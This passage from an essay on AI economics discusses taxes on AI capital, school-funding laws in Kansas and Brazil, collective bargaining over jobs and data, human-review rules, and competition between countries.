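A consumption tax eventually fails too if AI's owners reinvest nearly everything instead of spending it. For that case, Korinek and Lockwood consider how much of AI's growing capital to tax each year. Their simplest model gives about 4%, a common estimate of the rate at which people discount the future. But this assumes a government that wants to help people and can collect the tax from an AI system that owns the whole economy. The government would have very little to threaten that system with, so this would be the hardest of these taxes to enforce.

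### Laws that reserve money for schools

A new tax doesn't guarantee money for education, though some constitutions have provisions meant to do so. Drago and Laine suggest constitutional duties to meet people's basic needs, but past school laws show that such duties can fail under governments that dislike them.

The Kansas constitution requires the legislature to make "suitable provision" for financing schools. School districts sued after budget cuts, and the state Supreme Court ruled repeatedly that funding was inadequate or unfairly distributed. In 2016 it warned that schools might not be able to open the next year, and legislators who had attacked the court provided the money. Conservative groups tried to remove several of the judges at the 2016 election, but voters kept them. In 2019 the court accepted a further increase in funding.

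Brazil's 1934 constitution required governments to spend minimum shares of their tax revenue on education. Getúlio Vargas's dictatorship left the rule out of its 1937 constitution. The democratic constitution of 1946 restored it, and the military government's constitution of 1967 dropped it again. Congress brought it back in 1983, as military rule was ending.

The wording of these rules mattered less than who could defend them. In Kansas, the government obeyed the judges, and voters protected the judges. Brazil's rule disappeared when the rulers could replace the whole constitution. So a school law can restrain an elected government that wants to save money, but it can't by itself stop owners strong enough to abolish elections.

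### Bargaining over jobs and data

Workers can also make demands of employers directly. In *Empowering American Workers in the Age of AI*, Ramamurti describes how Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and won rules that stop studios from replacing them with AI or making them use it. Few others could do the same, because only 6% of private-sector workers in the United States belong to a union. Ramamurti suggests councils in which workers and employers set rules for AI across a whole industry, like California's council for fast-food wages. In Norway, unions have accepted automation in return for training, wage protection or help in moving to another job.

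Training is the part of that exchange that builds capability. But these agreements expire. The writers' contract lasted three years, and at each renewal the employer may have better AI and less reason to compromise.

People might keep leverage longer through what they know. Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that journalists, researchers, artists and others pool their information and bargain together over its use in AI. Copying information costs almost nothing, so people who sell it separately tend to get very little.

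Suppose the notes from 10,000 clinics add $100 million a year to the value of a medical AI, but losing any one clinic's notes would reduce that value by only $1,000. A clinic bargaining alone can get at most $1,000. If the clinics bargained together, they could ask for up to $10,000 each. Bargaining together would also help the experts who now undercut one another by selling their corrections to AI companies.

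Vincent and colleagues want governments to confirm that such groups don't break competition law, which exists partly to stop sellers from fixing prices together. Researchers would need better ways to measure how much each source of data contributes. The groups would also have to stop AI companies from taking the same information elsewhere without permission. Vincent and colleagues accept that labour could form harmful cartels of its own.

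AI that does people's jobs may still need fresh information about the world, so a data strike could give people leverage even when an ordinary strike would not. But a company can keep what its models have already learned, and it may find other ways to collect the rest. A group that expects this should ask for shares or lasting royalties instead of a single payment. Paying people for new information also gives them a reason to keep learning.

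### Rules that put people in charge of decisions

Governments could create demand for skill by requiring a competent person to take part in important decisions. Ramamurti notes that European Union law already requires human oversight of many AI systems that employers use to hire, assess or dismiss people. EU law also gives people who work through apps a right to human review of key decisions.

How much skill such a rule requires depends on its details. One person with 30 seconds for each decision can approve 1,000 AI decisions a day without understanding any of them. If each decision needs 20 minutes, the company must employ about 40 reviewers for the same workload, and it has a reason to want them trained. The law would need to require testing for reviewers, guarantee them time to disagree, and hold the company responsible when they miss something.

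Such rules are expensive, and people whose jobs depend on them gain from keeping them even if AI makes better decisions alone. The rules also conflict with the looser licensing that Acemoglu and colleagues recommend. Companies have resisted even milder rules. Colorado passed a law to protect people from AI in decisions about jobs, schooling and loans, but a court blocked it before it took effect, and the state began to consider a lighter one. Enforcement therefore depends on governments and courts, and so on the voters who can still influence them.

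### Income is not the same as capability

Families can spend a dividend on anything, so a government that wants them to learn may have to pay for schools instead. Korinek and Lockwood cite research on a similar choice, which finds that making payments conditional on work makes sense only if the work benefits other people, or benefits the workers in ways they overlook. A similar argument can support paying for schools instead of giving families the same money, because a neighbour who can follow a budget debate makes everyone's vote more useful.

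Singapore gives every adult credits that they can spend only on education and training. A country could fund such credits from a dividend or a consumption tax, so the money would pay for learning whether or not employers want it. People would still need some power to stop a later government from cancelling the credits.

| Measure | What people gain | Who could defend it |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-worker AI | Skill and wages | Employers, while the skill pays |
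| Public wealth fund | Income | Voters and courts |
| Personal shares | Income, and some power if the shares carry votes | Millions of small owners and the courts |
| Consumption or land tax | Nothing directly | Voters |
| Reserved school funding | Capability | Courts, parents and teachers |
| Union and data agreements | Income, training and some power | Members, while they can withhold something |
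| Human review rules | Skilled jobs and some power over decisions | Courts, professions and voters |

### Cost, growth and rival countries

Schools should become easier to fund if AI makes a country much richer. A country that spends 5% of its income on education would spend only 2.5% if its income doubled and its schools cost the same. But the extra income may all go to the owners of AI, who may not agree to pay for schools.

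The effect on growth is harder to dismiss, because a tax on AI capital leaves less to reinvest. Suppose this capital would grow by 20% a year without a tax. With Korinek and Lockwood's 4% tax, it would grow by about 15%, and after ten years the country would have a third less AI capital than a rival that didn't tax it. If people are less willing to wait for future consumption, the best tax in their model rises to about 11%, and the country would have about a third of its rival's capital after ten years. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, would accept slower growth because they think an economy should aim at people's wellbeing within environmental limits, but this is unlikely to persuade a government that fears an attack.

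In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine take the fear of rivals seriously, drawing on research by MacInnes and colleagues, who argue that countries can keep only the institutions that let them survive competition. Bronze weapons were so scarce that a small elite in chariots could dominate the battlefield. Iron was plentiful enough to arm much of the population, and power spread more widely. If AI is more like bronze, a country that spends heavily on its people could lose to one that doesn't.

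Countries could reduce this pressure by agreeing to tax AI at similar rates, though each would gain by cheating, and the exemption for American companies shows how hard such agreements are to keep. They could also start by taxing land and monopoly profits, which reduces investment little. Drago and Laine put more hope in building technologies that make a capable population an advantage over rivals. Such technologies would give even a frightened government a reason to fund schools, as long as people still added something to what its AI could do.
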